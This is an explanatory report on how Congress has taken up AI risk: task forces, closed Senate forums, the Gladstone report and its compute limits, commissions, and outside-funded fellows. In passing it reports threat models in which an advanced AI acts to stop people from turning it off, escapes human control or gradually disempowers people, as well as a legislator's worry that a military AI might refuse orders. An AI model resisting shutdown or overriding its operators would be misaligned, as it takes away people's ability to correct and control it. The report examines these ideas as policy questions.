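The House set up a bipartisan AI task force of 24 members instead of holding a series of meetings open to all members. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who had both attended Altman's 2023 dinner, led the task force, which consulted more than 100 experts. Its December 2024 report has chapters on subjects from agriculture to financial services.

Critics complained that the task force had neglected catastrophic risk. Its report had no chapter on the subject, whereas the Senate group had at least told its readers that experts disagreed about it. The choice of subjects partly reflects how Congress works, because a chapter on agriculture gives the agriculture committee something to act on, but no committee is responsible for loss of control. Members of both parties also had to sign the same document, which probably discouraged them from taking a side on a question that had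 divided the Senate's experts a year earlier.

### Two meetings in 2026

By 2026 legislators were raising the risks of AI themselves. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, opened the House Oversight subcommittee's April 16 roundtable by comparing one company's automated factories to Star Trek. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article posted on Rep. Dave Min's website, describes the mood darkening soon afterward, when Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

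Robert Atkinson, the founder of Omaar's think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He added that the government should seriously fund research on AI safety, because people need to know much more about how the models work. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a former Pentagon official, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress didn't act on national security concerns.

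Members had many different worries. Several brought up the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. Others asked about federal workers pasting sensitive data into chatbots, or about fake pornographic images of real people. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a military AI system might refuse on moral grounds to take lethal action, nearly the opposite of Crane's worry. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would act before "the house is on fire". As at the 2023 hearings, members raised so many topics that they had little time for any one of them.

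Senator Bernie Sanders, who has introduced a bill to pause AI development, arranged a much narrower meeting for September 16. He invited all senators to a private one-hour briefing, in a letter that Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, reported a week beforehand. There were three speakers:

- Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and left Google in 2023 to speak about AI's dangers
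- Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and helped write the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause
- Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in

Hinton told legislators they had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set up safeguards, according to an NBC News report cited by NDTV Profit (2026). He called the break-in a "little Chernobyl". He also told reporters that AI was now designing better AI and would get out of control unless people slowed down.

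The first half of that claim has some support, but it goes further than what the labs report. Anthropic said the next day that Claude was leading about a quarter of its AI research and development under human supervision. The company measured this itself, and supervised work is far from machines improving themselves unaided. Hinton's one-year deadline is a judgment, and other experts who share his worry would give a different one.

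*Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Russell had complained in 2023 that the Senate invited people with a financial interest in denying extreme risk, and Sanders avoided doing so. But he also left out people like Omaar, who had no AI company to protect and could have questioned Hinton's timeline. Sanders had billed the briefing as bipartisan, but reportedly only one Republican attended. Any AI law in 2027 will need Republican votes, so the briefing mostly missed the senators who would have to be persuaded.

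### The argument over secrecy

After the first forum, Schumer said that the participants had "talked to each other unvarnished" (Schumer, in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*). The working group later defended the closed format on the same grounds. The hosts wanted candid debate among experts who rarely meet, which is harder when the experts are also performing for a camera. In a closed meeting, senators can also ask what a neural network is without an opponent using the question in an advertisement.

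It is plausible that senators and experts speak more frankly in private, but the evidence for this is thin. Senators could not ask questions at the first forum, which was the best attended. At the doomsday forum, the experts were happy to publish their main arguments, and Russell's statement drew on his public testimony from July 2023. Senators evidently can raise the subject in public, since Kennedy asked witnesses on camera in May 2023 what they would do if AI might kill everyone. The p(doom) round might have gone differently on television, but participants described it to a reporter within two days.

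Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected to the closed meetings from the start. In June 2023 they and the youth group Encode Justice wrote to Schumer, asking him to open the meetings and publish the briefing materials. Elizabeth Warren, who attended the first forum, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". On November 30, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) made three main criticisms of the closed meetings in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*.

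The Senate reportedly released no comprehensive public record. The roadmap's summaries and linked statements are a useful partial record, but they don't show what senators asked, or whether or how Casado answered Bengio. The biggest gap is the first forum, which had the most senators and the most famous executives. The roadmap links to no written statements for it.

Hickok and Rotenberg also argued that the forums gave technology executives extraordinary access. This is clearly right about the first forum and the national security forum, where Schumer sent the opening questions to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. It is less true of the rest. Industry supplied about 41 percent of participants in the first six forums, and many of the other participants were critics of the industry. But participants didn't necessarily get equal time. People at the fourth forum told Miller that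 the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, got a notable share of the time, partly because the format let people speak more freely than a hearing does. Outsiders can't check this because there is no transcript.

Their last and weakest criticism is that secrecy contributed to the failure of AI bills in that Congress, because without public hearings neither the press nor the public understood the proposals. But the Senate held public hearings on AI throughout 2023, including three in the week of the first forum. Schumer blames Republicans for walking away from the negotiations, and the bills might well have failed even if the forums had been public.

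Publishing a transcript after a delay would answer much of the objection to closed meetings, though it would also discourage some of the candor that Schumer wanted. Senate Democrats have again chosen Schumer as their leader, and Hickok and Rotenberg want the next majority leader to commit to a timetable for legislation and to public hearings early in the new Congress.

There are also plans for a select committee on AI in 2027. Congress sets up select committees for particular subjects, and this one could question executives and their critics together, in public and with a transcript. It could also meet in private, so how open it is would depend largely on who chairs it.

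## What have government-commissioned studies told Congress?

On February 26, 2024, while Schumer's working group was still preparing its roadmap, the State Department received a report that called on Congress to ban the training of AI models above a certain amount of computing power and to create an agency to license frontier developers who stayed below the limit. These recommendations went much further than what the senators later proposed.

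Nobody in Congress ordered this report, but Congress has set up several commissions that dealt with AI. Their proposals have become law more easily, especially the ones about money and competition with China.

### The Gladstone report

Edouard Harris, his brother Jeremie and Mark Beall wrote the report for Gladstone AI, a four-person company that ran technical briefings for government employees. The brothers had been briefing officials since 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*, officials often agreed that the risks were significant but said another team was responsible for them.

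The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation works on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and its mandate includes emerging technologies. In October 2022, after a briefing from Gladstone, the bureau invited bids for a report that would help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract. It spent 13 months on the work and spoke to more than 200 people in governments, AI labs, cloud companies and safety organizations. TIME was the first to report on the 247-page document, two weeks after Gladstone delivered it.

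The executive summary of *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) defined catastrophic risks as anything up to and including human extinction. One of the two it focused on was weaponization, the use of AI to design or carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. One example was a future system that could crash the North American power grid on a one-sentence command.

The other was loss of control, which they expected mainly from artificial general intelligence (AGI). They argued that a sufficiently advanced system would act to stop people from turning it off, because it couldn't finish its task once it was off. They thought competition made both dangers worse. The first company to build AGI might collect most of the profits, so each lab has an immediate reason to move fast and much less reason to spend money on security.

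Harris and colleagues proposed that the executive branch start within one to three years, with interim safeguards, an office to monitor advanced AI and tighter controls on chip exports. Congress would then create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to license developers and to suspend licenses in an emergency. Congress would also make companies liable for damage, with criminal penalties for the worst conduct. Later, an international agency would check that other countries were following similar rules.

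### Computing limits and model weights

The proposed ban on large training runs is based on what Harris and colleagues call a breakout timeline, the time someone would need to train a system from scratch that matches the best existing one. In their view, if the government needs 18 months to notice a dangerous project and prepare for it, regulators should limit computing power so that nobody could match the best system in less time. They illustrated this with a set of rules under which matching GPT-4 would take 18 months even on worst-case assumptions.

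The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the resulting numbers in *On the Gladstone Report*. The measure is the number of calculations used in training:

- From 10^23 operations, a developer would have to check the model's abilities. A score of 70 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, would move it up a tier.
- From 10^24, stricter rules would apply, since the authors thought a leak of such a model could seriously harm national security.
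- From 10^25, nobody could train a model at all for now.

An outside estimate put GPT-4's training compute at about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so the example would have prohibited a model that millions of people were already using. Mowshowitz supported tiers in principle but thought these were far too strict, because regulators would have had to withdraw existing models or give their owners a monopoly. He didn't think a ban could sensibly start below 10^27.

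The authors replied, in a comment under his review, that the numbers were only examples and that any fixed threshold would soon be out of date. TIME had also described the limit as an example. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but answered that people would treat the figures as a proposal anyway, so the authors should have used ones they would actually choose. He was probably right about the readers, since an aide with ten minutes for a long report will remember that it would have banned GPT-4.

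Computing limits also weaken as programmers get the same ability from less computing. Harris and colleagues acknowledged that this might eventually make the approach impractical. They suggested the new agency could explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but conceded that doing so might hurt American companies and prove unworkable.

They also wanted the authorities to "urgently" consider banning the release of powerful models' weights, with jail as a possible penalty. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Edouard Harris told TIME that open source was generally wonderful and that the team had looked hard for an alternative. The team made the recommendation because stripping a model's safeguards is cheap and easy once its weights are public, and no one can take the weights back.

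Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sympathized with the concern but asked whether open-source developers would move to Europe. An American ban would not stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights, but it could keep the best American models from spreading this way, which would matter as long as those models were well ahead.

### A report for the State Department, not by it

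The first page of Gladstone's report has a disclaimer that the contents don't reflect the views of the State Department or the US government. A department official repeated this to CNN, according to Egan's *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene*. In June the department told The Washington Times (2024) that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" that officials might consult, and noted that AI experts disagree about the risk. The department did not answer TIME's question about whether the bureau had added AI to its list.

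Some of the coverage did not distinguish between commissioning the report and writing it. CNN's headline correctly called it "State Dept.-commissioned", but TweakTown, a technology site, called it "the US State Department report". The headline of Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024) said that AI was creating new categories of weapons of mass destruction, whereas the report itself described "WMD-like" risks. Most headlines led with extinction, which the report described as the worst case.

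Gladstone AI (2024) also used the connection in a press release that June, describing itself as the company behind the first US government-commissioned action plan for advanced AI safety. This is accurate, but a busy reader can easily take it to mean that the government has a plan.

### Criticism of the evidence

The report's weakest figure is its estimate of the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. People at frontier labs gave answers from 4 to 20 percent, which the report describes as informal and probably biased. *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (Krietzberg, 2024) says one of the Harris brothers later wrote on X that they had asked only "5-10" people. He added that 20 percent was something of an outlier, but that people working on the most advanced systems had given higher numbers.

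Critics told VentureBeat and posted online that the survey was unscientific, and they were right about this part of the report. The question was also vague, because an election can have global and irreversible effects. No one noticed such an AI incident in 2024, but that is only weak evidence against a 4 percent risk.

The report's anonymous interviews are harder to judge. One lab employee said that openly releasing one unnamed model would be "horribly bad" because its powers of persuasion could "break democracy". Mowshowitz, who generally agreed with the report, thought the employee was probably wrong about that model. He noted that the report quoted only three people on the labs' lack of preparation for loss of control. A skeptic could assume these were the three most worried people out of 200. Mowshowitz wanted to know what share of those interviewed thought their own lab was unprepared.

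The Harrises told The Washington Times that they would not say which labs had which problems because they wanted to protect their sources. Protecting sources is a good reason to leave out names, but it doesn't explain why they couldn't publish a count.

Some of their security findings were more specific. They described researchers taking laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work on AI models. They also described a security official at one lab who thought China couldn't have stolen anything because no Chinese model of equal quality had appeared publicly. Google DeepMind responded that it takes security seriously. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't reply.

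On loss of control, the authors conceded that there was "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would behave dangerously or that it would behave safely. They relied on theoretical arguments and on experiments with weaker systems. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, had said the year before that "there's no science in X risk", meaning extinction risk. The Hugging Face break-in has since added some evidence, but it did not involve a system trying to stop people from turning it off.

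Allen doubted that Congress would adopt the plan, calling a ban on large training runs "extremely unlikely" unless an outside shock changed the government's approach. He has been right so far, since federal testing is still voluntary. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that the report contained "a lot of hype" about AGI but also useful ideas, especially on the security of the AI supply chain.

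Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that Gladstone had taken no outside funding and had no stake in the outcome. The claim to have no stake seems true of the major recommendations, which would have made the brothers unpopular in the industry they came from. It is less true of the advice to spend heavily on educating officials about AI, because Gladstone sold AI training to the government.

Beall left Gladstone and launched Americans for AI Safety, a political fund-raising committee, on the day the report came out. He told VentureBeat that "now, the real work begins" and that Congress needed to pass its first law. Jeremie Harris said the company had no part in the timing, but it made a technical study look like the start of a campaign.

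### How it reached Congress

There is little direct evidence that legislators used the Gladstone report. A few senators discussed it with reporters when it came out, and several members of Congress thought its ideas sounded viable, according to SAN's *Senate chairman says Congress 'hardly up to the challenge' of regulating AI*. Dick Durbin, the chairman in the headline, was talking about how little the responsible committees knew. Josh Hawley predicted that technology companies would keep any AI bill off the Senate floor. He and Richard Blumenthal already had a plan for an independent body to license AI developers, so the report supported a position they held.

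In June 2024, Gladstone released a shorter policy guide written for Congress. It recommended open hearings, a liability law, protection for whistleblowers at the labs, and licenses for AI developers, chip suppliers and data centers. Gladstone also wanted developers to show that a model was safe before building it. Bengio had made a similar recommendation to senators the previous December.

The closest thing to a legislative version of the report came five weeks after it appeared. In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, both Republicans, Jack Reed, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, proposed requiring federal licenses to release the most advanced models. They wrote that the State Department had warned about the danger, but they cited a different study, by the department's International Security Advisory Board. Ambassador Bonnie Jenkins, then the under secretary for arms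 control, had requested that study, which covered subjects from nuclear weapons to export controls, ExecutiveGov reported.

The senators' plan was also narrower than Gladstone's. It would have covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which Gladstone's example banned training altogether. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) urged the senators to add the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems, which can cause a catastrophe even when their users mean well. In June Romney told Roll Call (2024) that the United States had still taken no regulatory action on such outcomes.

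The plan became a bill, which Senator Maggie Hassan's office described in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The bill, which Congress didn't pass, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, again to deal with misuse.

Beall and his co-authors have had more lasting access to Congress than their report. He testified to the House select committee on China in June 2025 and joined the House Oversight roundtable in April 2026. In his testimony, Beall (2025) told members that the United States was in two races with China. It could win the commercial race through "deregulation and acceleration", but the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived", and might call for a treaty. He did not mention the Gladstone report or a licensing agency. He kept the report's warning about extinction but offered a remedy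 that a Republican committee on China was more likely to accept than a new regulator.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examined what the government would need if it ran a superintelligence project itself, including secure data centers, protection from spies and a clear chain of command. Another body had already asked Congress to fund a similar project.

### Studies that Congress ordered

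Congress can order a study by law. The law usually specifies who will appoint the authors and when they have to report, so members have some reason to pay attention to the results.

| Study | Who asked for it | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, final report, 2021 | Congress, in the defense law for 2019 | 15 commissioners, chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive |
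| US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, annual reports | Congress, in a 2000 law | 12 commissioners, chosen by congressional leaders of both parties |
| RAND, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, 2024 | Congress, in a 2022 law, through the Department of Homeland Security | Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization |
| National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, final report, 2025 | Congress, in the defense law for 2022 | Commissioners including four sitting members of Congress |

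The AI commission's members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. They mainly feared that China would overtake the United States, but they also warned that AI could help an adversary engineer pathogens. Their report included draft legislative text, which saves congressional staff a great deal of work. Congress adopted a recommendation from one of their earlier reports, for a steering committee on emerging technology at the Pentagon, in the defense act for 2021.

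The commission also wanted the government to affirm that only a human can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The defense act for 2025 contains a similar statement of policy, that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Few people oppose this principle, so it is hard to know how much credit the commission deserves.

The commission's most visible influence on the Senate came three years after it published its final report, when the Senate AI Working Group took its $32 billion spending target directly from that report.

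Congress gave the commission only three years. According to AI Today (2025), its staff continued their work after Henry Kissinger suggested as a model a private study project he had led for the Rockefeller family in the 1950s. The commission's successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a nonprofit that Schmidt set up, and it continues to give advice with private funding.

The first recommendation in the US-China commission's November 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea (not Todd Kuiken, the CRS analyst), told Axios (2025) that the program would work through contracts with AI companies. Commissioners later circulated the report among legislators and officials.

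When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of people losing control of AGI, he said there were "definitely risks along the way", but that he would rather the American government had the technology than China's. This doesn't really answer the question, because it assumes that whichever government builds AGI will control it. If Beall is right about the second race, an American system that nobody could control would be about as dangerous as a Chinese one.

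Schmidt, who had chaired the AI commission, opposed such a push in a paper he published with other technology leaders, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025). They warned that the race itself was dangerous because China would not stand by and might sabotage the project. This advice conflicted with that of another group of congressional advisers, which had recommended a race to AGI.

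Congress hasn't created the AGI program. The closest thing in law is the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee, which isn't instructed to build AGI. The commission's 2025 report instead recommended a national goal for quantum computing.

**RAND's assessment.** Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a defense bill. The act is unusual because it defines existential risk in federal law, as the potential for human extinction. It directed the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess existential risks that could arise in the next 30 years.

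RAND, whose AI work has drawn criticism for its funding from the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, did the assessment for the government. It covered six hazards: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. RAND treated AI mostly as something that could make the other hazards worse, for instance by helping someone start a pandemic, but it also considered whether people could gradually lose power to AI systems.

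This is the only one of the four studies that began with catastrophe as its subject. Comparing AI with asteroids helps an office decide where to direct its effort, but the comparison is uneven because astronomers can count craters and track objects in space, whereas estimates of AI risk depend largely on expert judgment. The act also required a strategy for protecting civilians after a catastrophe. No law limiting frontier AI has followed from the assessment.

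Senator Todd Young, one of the four hosts of the AI Insight Forums, chaired the biotechnology commission. Its other members included Senator Alex Padilla, Representatives Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna, and Schmidt. In April 2025 the commission warned that China could soon dominate biotechnology, including its military uses, and asked for at least $15 billion over five years. The Congressional Research Service includes its short guide to the commission's final report in its list of AI publications.

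The 2026 defense law restricted federal business with certain Chinese biotechnology companies, as the commission had recommended. That provision reduces dependence on China but does not stop anyone from using an American AI model to design a pathogen.

Serving on a commission probably teaches legislators more than any report can. Young and Khanna had to question witnesses, argue over the text and defend it to colleagues, and they could introduce the bills themselves. Gladstone had to find a sponsor for each of its ideas, and no bipartisan group had voted on any of them.

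### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio leads the closest thing to an international scientific assessment of these risks, which governments agreed to at a summit in Britain in November 2023. Experts nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, advised on the first full edition, published in January 2025. A second edition followed in February 2026.

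The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on misuse, accidents and loss of control, and says where researchers disagree. It deliberately avoids recommending policies. An aide might find it more useful than the Gladstone report because it rests mainly on published research that she can look up, rather than on private interviews.

There is little public sign that Congress has used the International AI Safety Report. Congress didn't order it, no committee has a duty to respond to it, and, as a long survey by an international panel, it has no obvious sponsor on Capitol Hill. Legislators have heard much more from its chair, Yoshua Bengio. A committee could easily change this by asking him, or one of the American contributors, to present the next edition at a public hearing.

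## Do outside-funded fellows shape how offices see AI risk?

The International AI Safety Report would be more useful to Congress if more offices had someone who could judge its claims. In some offices that person is a technology fellow, who works there for about a year and is paid by an outside organization. The fellow reads drafts and may write the memo that the member takes into a hearing, whereas lobbyists and professors visit for half an hour.

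Congress has hosted outside-funded fellows for decades. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists a health policy program from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, another from a society of child development researchers, and a program for enlisted members of the Air Force, who work for members of Congress who vote on the Air Force's budget. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) started its fellowships in 1973 with seven people on Capitol Hill. It now places more than 250 a year across the federal government, according to the unofficial page *AAAS STPF*.

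AI fellows became controversial in October 2023, when Politico reported that a foundation worried about AI catastrophe was paying for more than a dozen of them in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

### From application to desk

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that has placed fellows since 2022, recruits specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* describes the application process for 2027. Applicants had until August 30, 2026, to answer written questions, with interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test to follow. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November.

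Horizon fellows train part-time and online from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, and then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field. In April and May they interview with offices they have chosen. Most get several offers, and Horizon starts paying them when they start work.

TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists only in Congress, trains its fellows after they arrive in Washington. Applicants write a technology policy memo, and the first reviewers don't see their names. According to TechCongress (2026), sixteen fellows arrived in January 2026 for three weeks of training, which included classes on memos, oversight letters and planning a hearing, and a tour of the Congressional Research Service. They interviewed with congressional offices in February and March.

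In both programs, fellows and offices choose each other. A fellow who worries about AI-designed viruses will tend to look for an office that wants to work on them, and an office that wants help with data centers will look for a different fellow. So if a fellow's views resemble an office's bills, the resemblance may predate the fellow's arrival.

Fellows do much the same work as regular aides. According to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, many spend their time reading bills, following the news, meeting with outside groups and advising staff. Some organize hearings or draft oversight letters, and TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* lists writing legislation among their duties. Kiri Wagstaff, the AAAS fellow who advised Senator Mark Kelly, analyzed other people's AI bills, met with companies and federal agencies, and taught Kelly's staff to use AI. A fellow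 might, for example, work out whether a bill's definition of a frontier model would accidentally cover a hospital's chatbot, then meet with a lobbyist who wants the definition changed.

According to press accounts, the legal basis for these salaries is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay for fellows in government. Fellows in Congress must follow House and Senate ethics rules, including limits on gifts and on payment for speeches, and they may have to disclose their finances. TechCongress requires its fellows to sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest. The statement also covers the finances of their partners and dependents.

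These safeguards mostly cover the fellow's own finances. The dispute centers on the possibility that an office follows all of them while a fellow works on a bill that matters a great deal to whoever pays the fellow's salary.

### Size, pay and donors

| | Horizon | TechCongress | AAAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | More than 80 placed since 2022 | 16 in 2026, more than 130 in total | More than 250 a year, with 36 in Congress by Wagstaff's count |
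| Placements | Federal agencies, Congress, think tanks | Congress only, with equal numbers for each party | All branches of government |
| Money | Foundations and individual donors | No companies, and no funder above 20 percent of the budget | For the 2023 AI group, about 35 percent from five technology companies |

The Horizon Institute for Public Service gave its total number of placements in an early 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. Only a minority of those placements were in Congress.

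Horizon pays much more than TechCongress. Its 2027 fellows will earn a base salary of $130,000, up from $105,000 in 2023, and a new senior tier will start at $190,000. TechCongress pays its early-career fellows at a rate of $78,000 a year. In *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023), Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot said that paying too much would attract people who wouldn't accept a government salary afterwards. The senior tier seems to test that limit, although an engineer at a frontier lab would probably still take a large pay cut to join.

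Zwetsloot started Horizon with help from Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which incubated the program and provided almost $3 million for its first class. Open Philanthropy's main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, counts $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million of that, about 39 percent.

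The next two sources, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, together gave $14 million. Both manage giving accounts for wealthy people, so the filings don't show whose money it was. Horizon has also named smaller supporters, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund.

TechCongress tells applicants that it takes no corporate money, and it caps each funder's share at a fifth of its budget. These rules make the program less dependent on any one funder, though they don't keep every interest out, since foundations have opinions too. Horizon's past funding from Good Ventures would exceed the cap, and the AAAS group's funding from technology companies would violate the ban on corporate money.

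### What Politico reported

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarized the October report for Fortune. Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Martin Heinrich, the three senators who ran the AI Insight Forums with Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow whose salary came from Open Philanthropy. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a plan to license AI developers. His fellow had come to Congress directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

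Politico described the fellows as part of a network pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks. Critics feared that this would divert Congress from more immediate rules that would restrict technology companies. They could also point to Open Philanthropy's 2017 commitment of $30 million to OpenAI.

The network extended to think tanks that advise Congress. Open Philanthropy was the main funder of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that opened in 2019 with $55 million from the foundation. Zwetsloot worked there before he started Horizon. Jason Matheny, who founded CSET, went on to run RAND, the research organization that assessed catastrophic risks for Congress. He also sat on Horizon's advisory board at one point. Politico reported in December 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI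 and biosecurity.

RAND's influence was clearest in the executive branch. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (late 2025) reports that Matheny told a staff meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action due the following week.

CSET, RAND and Horizon have all depended to some degree on the same donor. An aide who reads a CSET paper, hears from a RAND researcher and then asks a Horizon fellow for a second opinion may therefore be relying on sources that are less independent than she thinks. She can't tell from the grants alone whether the donor picked the three organizations because they already agreed with one another or because they were good at different things. She would be wise to ask someone outside the group as well.

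Politico's December report on the AAAS fellows raised nearly the opposite concern. AAAS had assembled a special group of six AI specialists for the Senate that summer. More than 130 people applied, according to Knowledgespeak, although they had only two weeks. Wagstaff interviewed on August 15, had an offer on August 18 and flew to Washington on August 30.

Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the money for AAAS's AI group, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, a Korean account of the Politico story. Scientific foundations, nonprofits and individuals supplied the rest. Most of AAAS's other technology programs rely mainly on the federal government or scientific foundations.

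Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) reported that the six went to Senators Kelly, Rounds, Heinrich, Ron Wyden and Bill Cassidy and to the Senate Banking Committee. Rounds and Heinrich therefore appear in both stories. If the donors were steering the two senators' offices, Open Philanthropy presumably pushed them toward fear of catastrophe, while at least some of the companies would have preferred light rules.

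### The conflict-of-interest objection

Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress," where they might write the laws that govern it, and called this a conflict of interest.

His description fits the AAAS group better than Horizon, the program he was criticizing. Companies that sell AI helped pay for the AAAS fellows. Horizon's largest known donor, the foundation Open Philanthropy, supported stricter rules for the largest models. But Open Philanthropy had a history with OpenAI, and one of the fellows it funded had just left the company, so he wasn't entirely wrong about Horizon.

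Zwetsloot answered that people who have worked at a big AI company don't necessarily support it, and that some are quite critical because of what they saw there. That is plausible, and Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in 2026 did much to get senators talking about a bill, is one example. But the answer doesn't address fellows who hope to go back. About a third of TechCongress's alumni return to industry, in jobs closer to policy, while about a third go into government and a third join think tanks or civil society groups.

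Horizon also says that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. It says host offices direct the fellows' work. Zwetsloot said the relationship with Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" from the beginning.

These assurances, if accurate, rule out donors giving fellows instructions. But a program can still develop an unintended slant because of who applies. The listing *2026 Horizon Fellowship* appeared under "Global catastrophic risks" on a jobs board for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and that Moskovitz has publicly identified with. Horizon also recruited with a post called *Want to work on US emerging tech policy* on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have argued about AI and extinction for years.

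If most applicants already think that AI might kill everyone, a neutral selection process will still mostly pick people who believe that. Horizon also recruits through university careers offices, so the pool is somewhat mixed. A source close to the institute told the Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and that some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments and burdensome rules. The source was anonymous and friendly to Horizon, but the claim about published essays is easy to check.

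Horizon's leaders aren't all on one side of the debate either. Cause IQ, which compiles information on nonprofits, lists as a board member Michael Kratsios, who later became President Trump's science adviser.

Offices have said little in public. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana had a Horizon fellow when he introduced a major bill on chip exports, and his office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. Offices do hire fellows, though, and by the end of 2025, 35 of TechCongress's more than 130 fellows had taken permanent jobs as congressional staff. A chief of staff would be unlikely to hire a fellow she thought was quietly working for a donor, but she might well hire one whose opinions she had come to share.

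In other settings, people with a conflict of interest step aside. A judge who owns shares in a company doesn't hear its case, whether or not the shares would affect her judgment. Congress can't easily apply this rule to fellows, because an office with one AI specialist can't take her off AI bills without defeating the purpose of having her. The remaining option is to disclose who funds her, which is easier but only helps if people read the disclosure.

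### The licensing objection

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, was among those who objected to the licensing rules that some of Open Philanthropy's allies favored. Critics worry that licenses would protect the largest labs, and Sam Altman faced the same charge of regulatory capture.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that rules for frontier models would give smaller developers an advantage, because the rules would put costs on companies that already have vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and exempt smaller developers who build less dangerous systems. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, thought any limit on who may work on risky AI would leave today's leaders in front.

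Altman had offered small firms the same exemption, which would do nothing for a company about to catch up with the leaders.

The claim that fellows put licensing on the agenda is weaker. Altman had already proposed licensing to senators in May 2023. Blumenthal developed his plan with Josh Hawley, whose office isn't among those in Lazzaro's account. An expert from OpenAI may well have improved the plan's details, but Blumenthal didn't need one to get the idea.

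### What the fellows worked on

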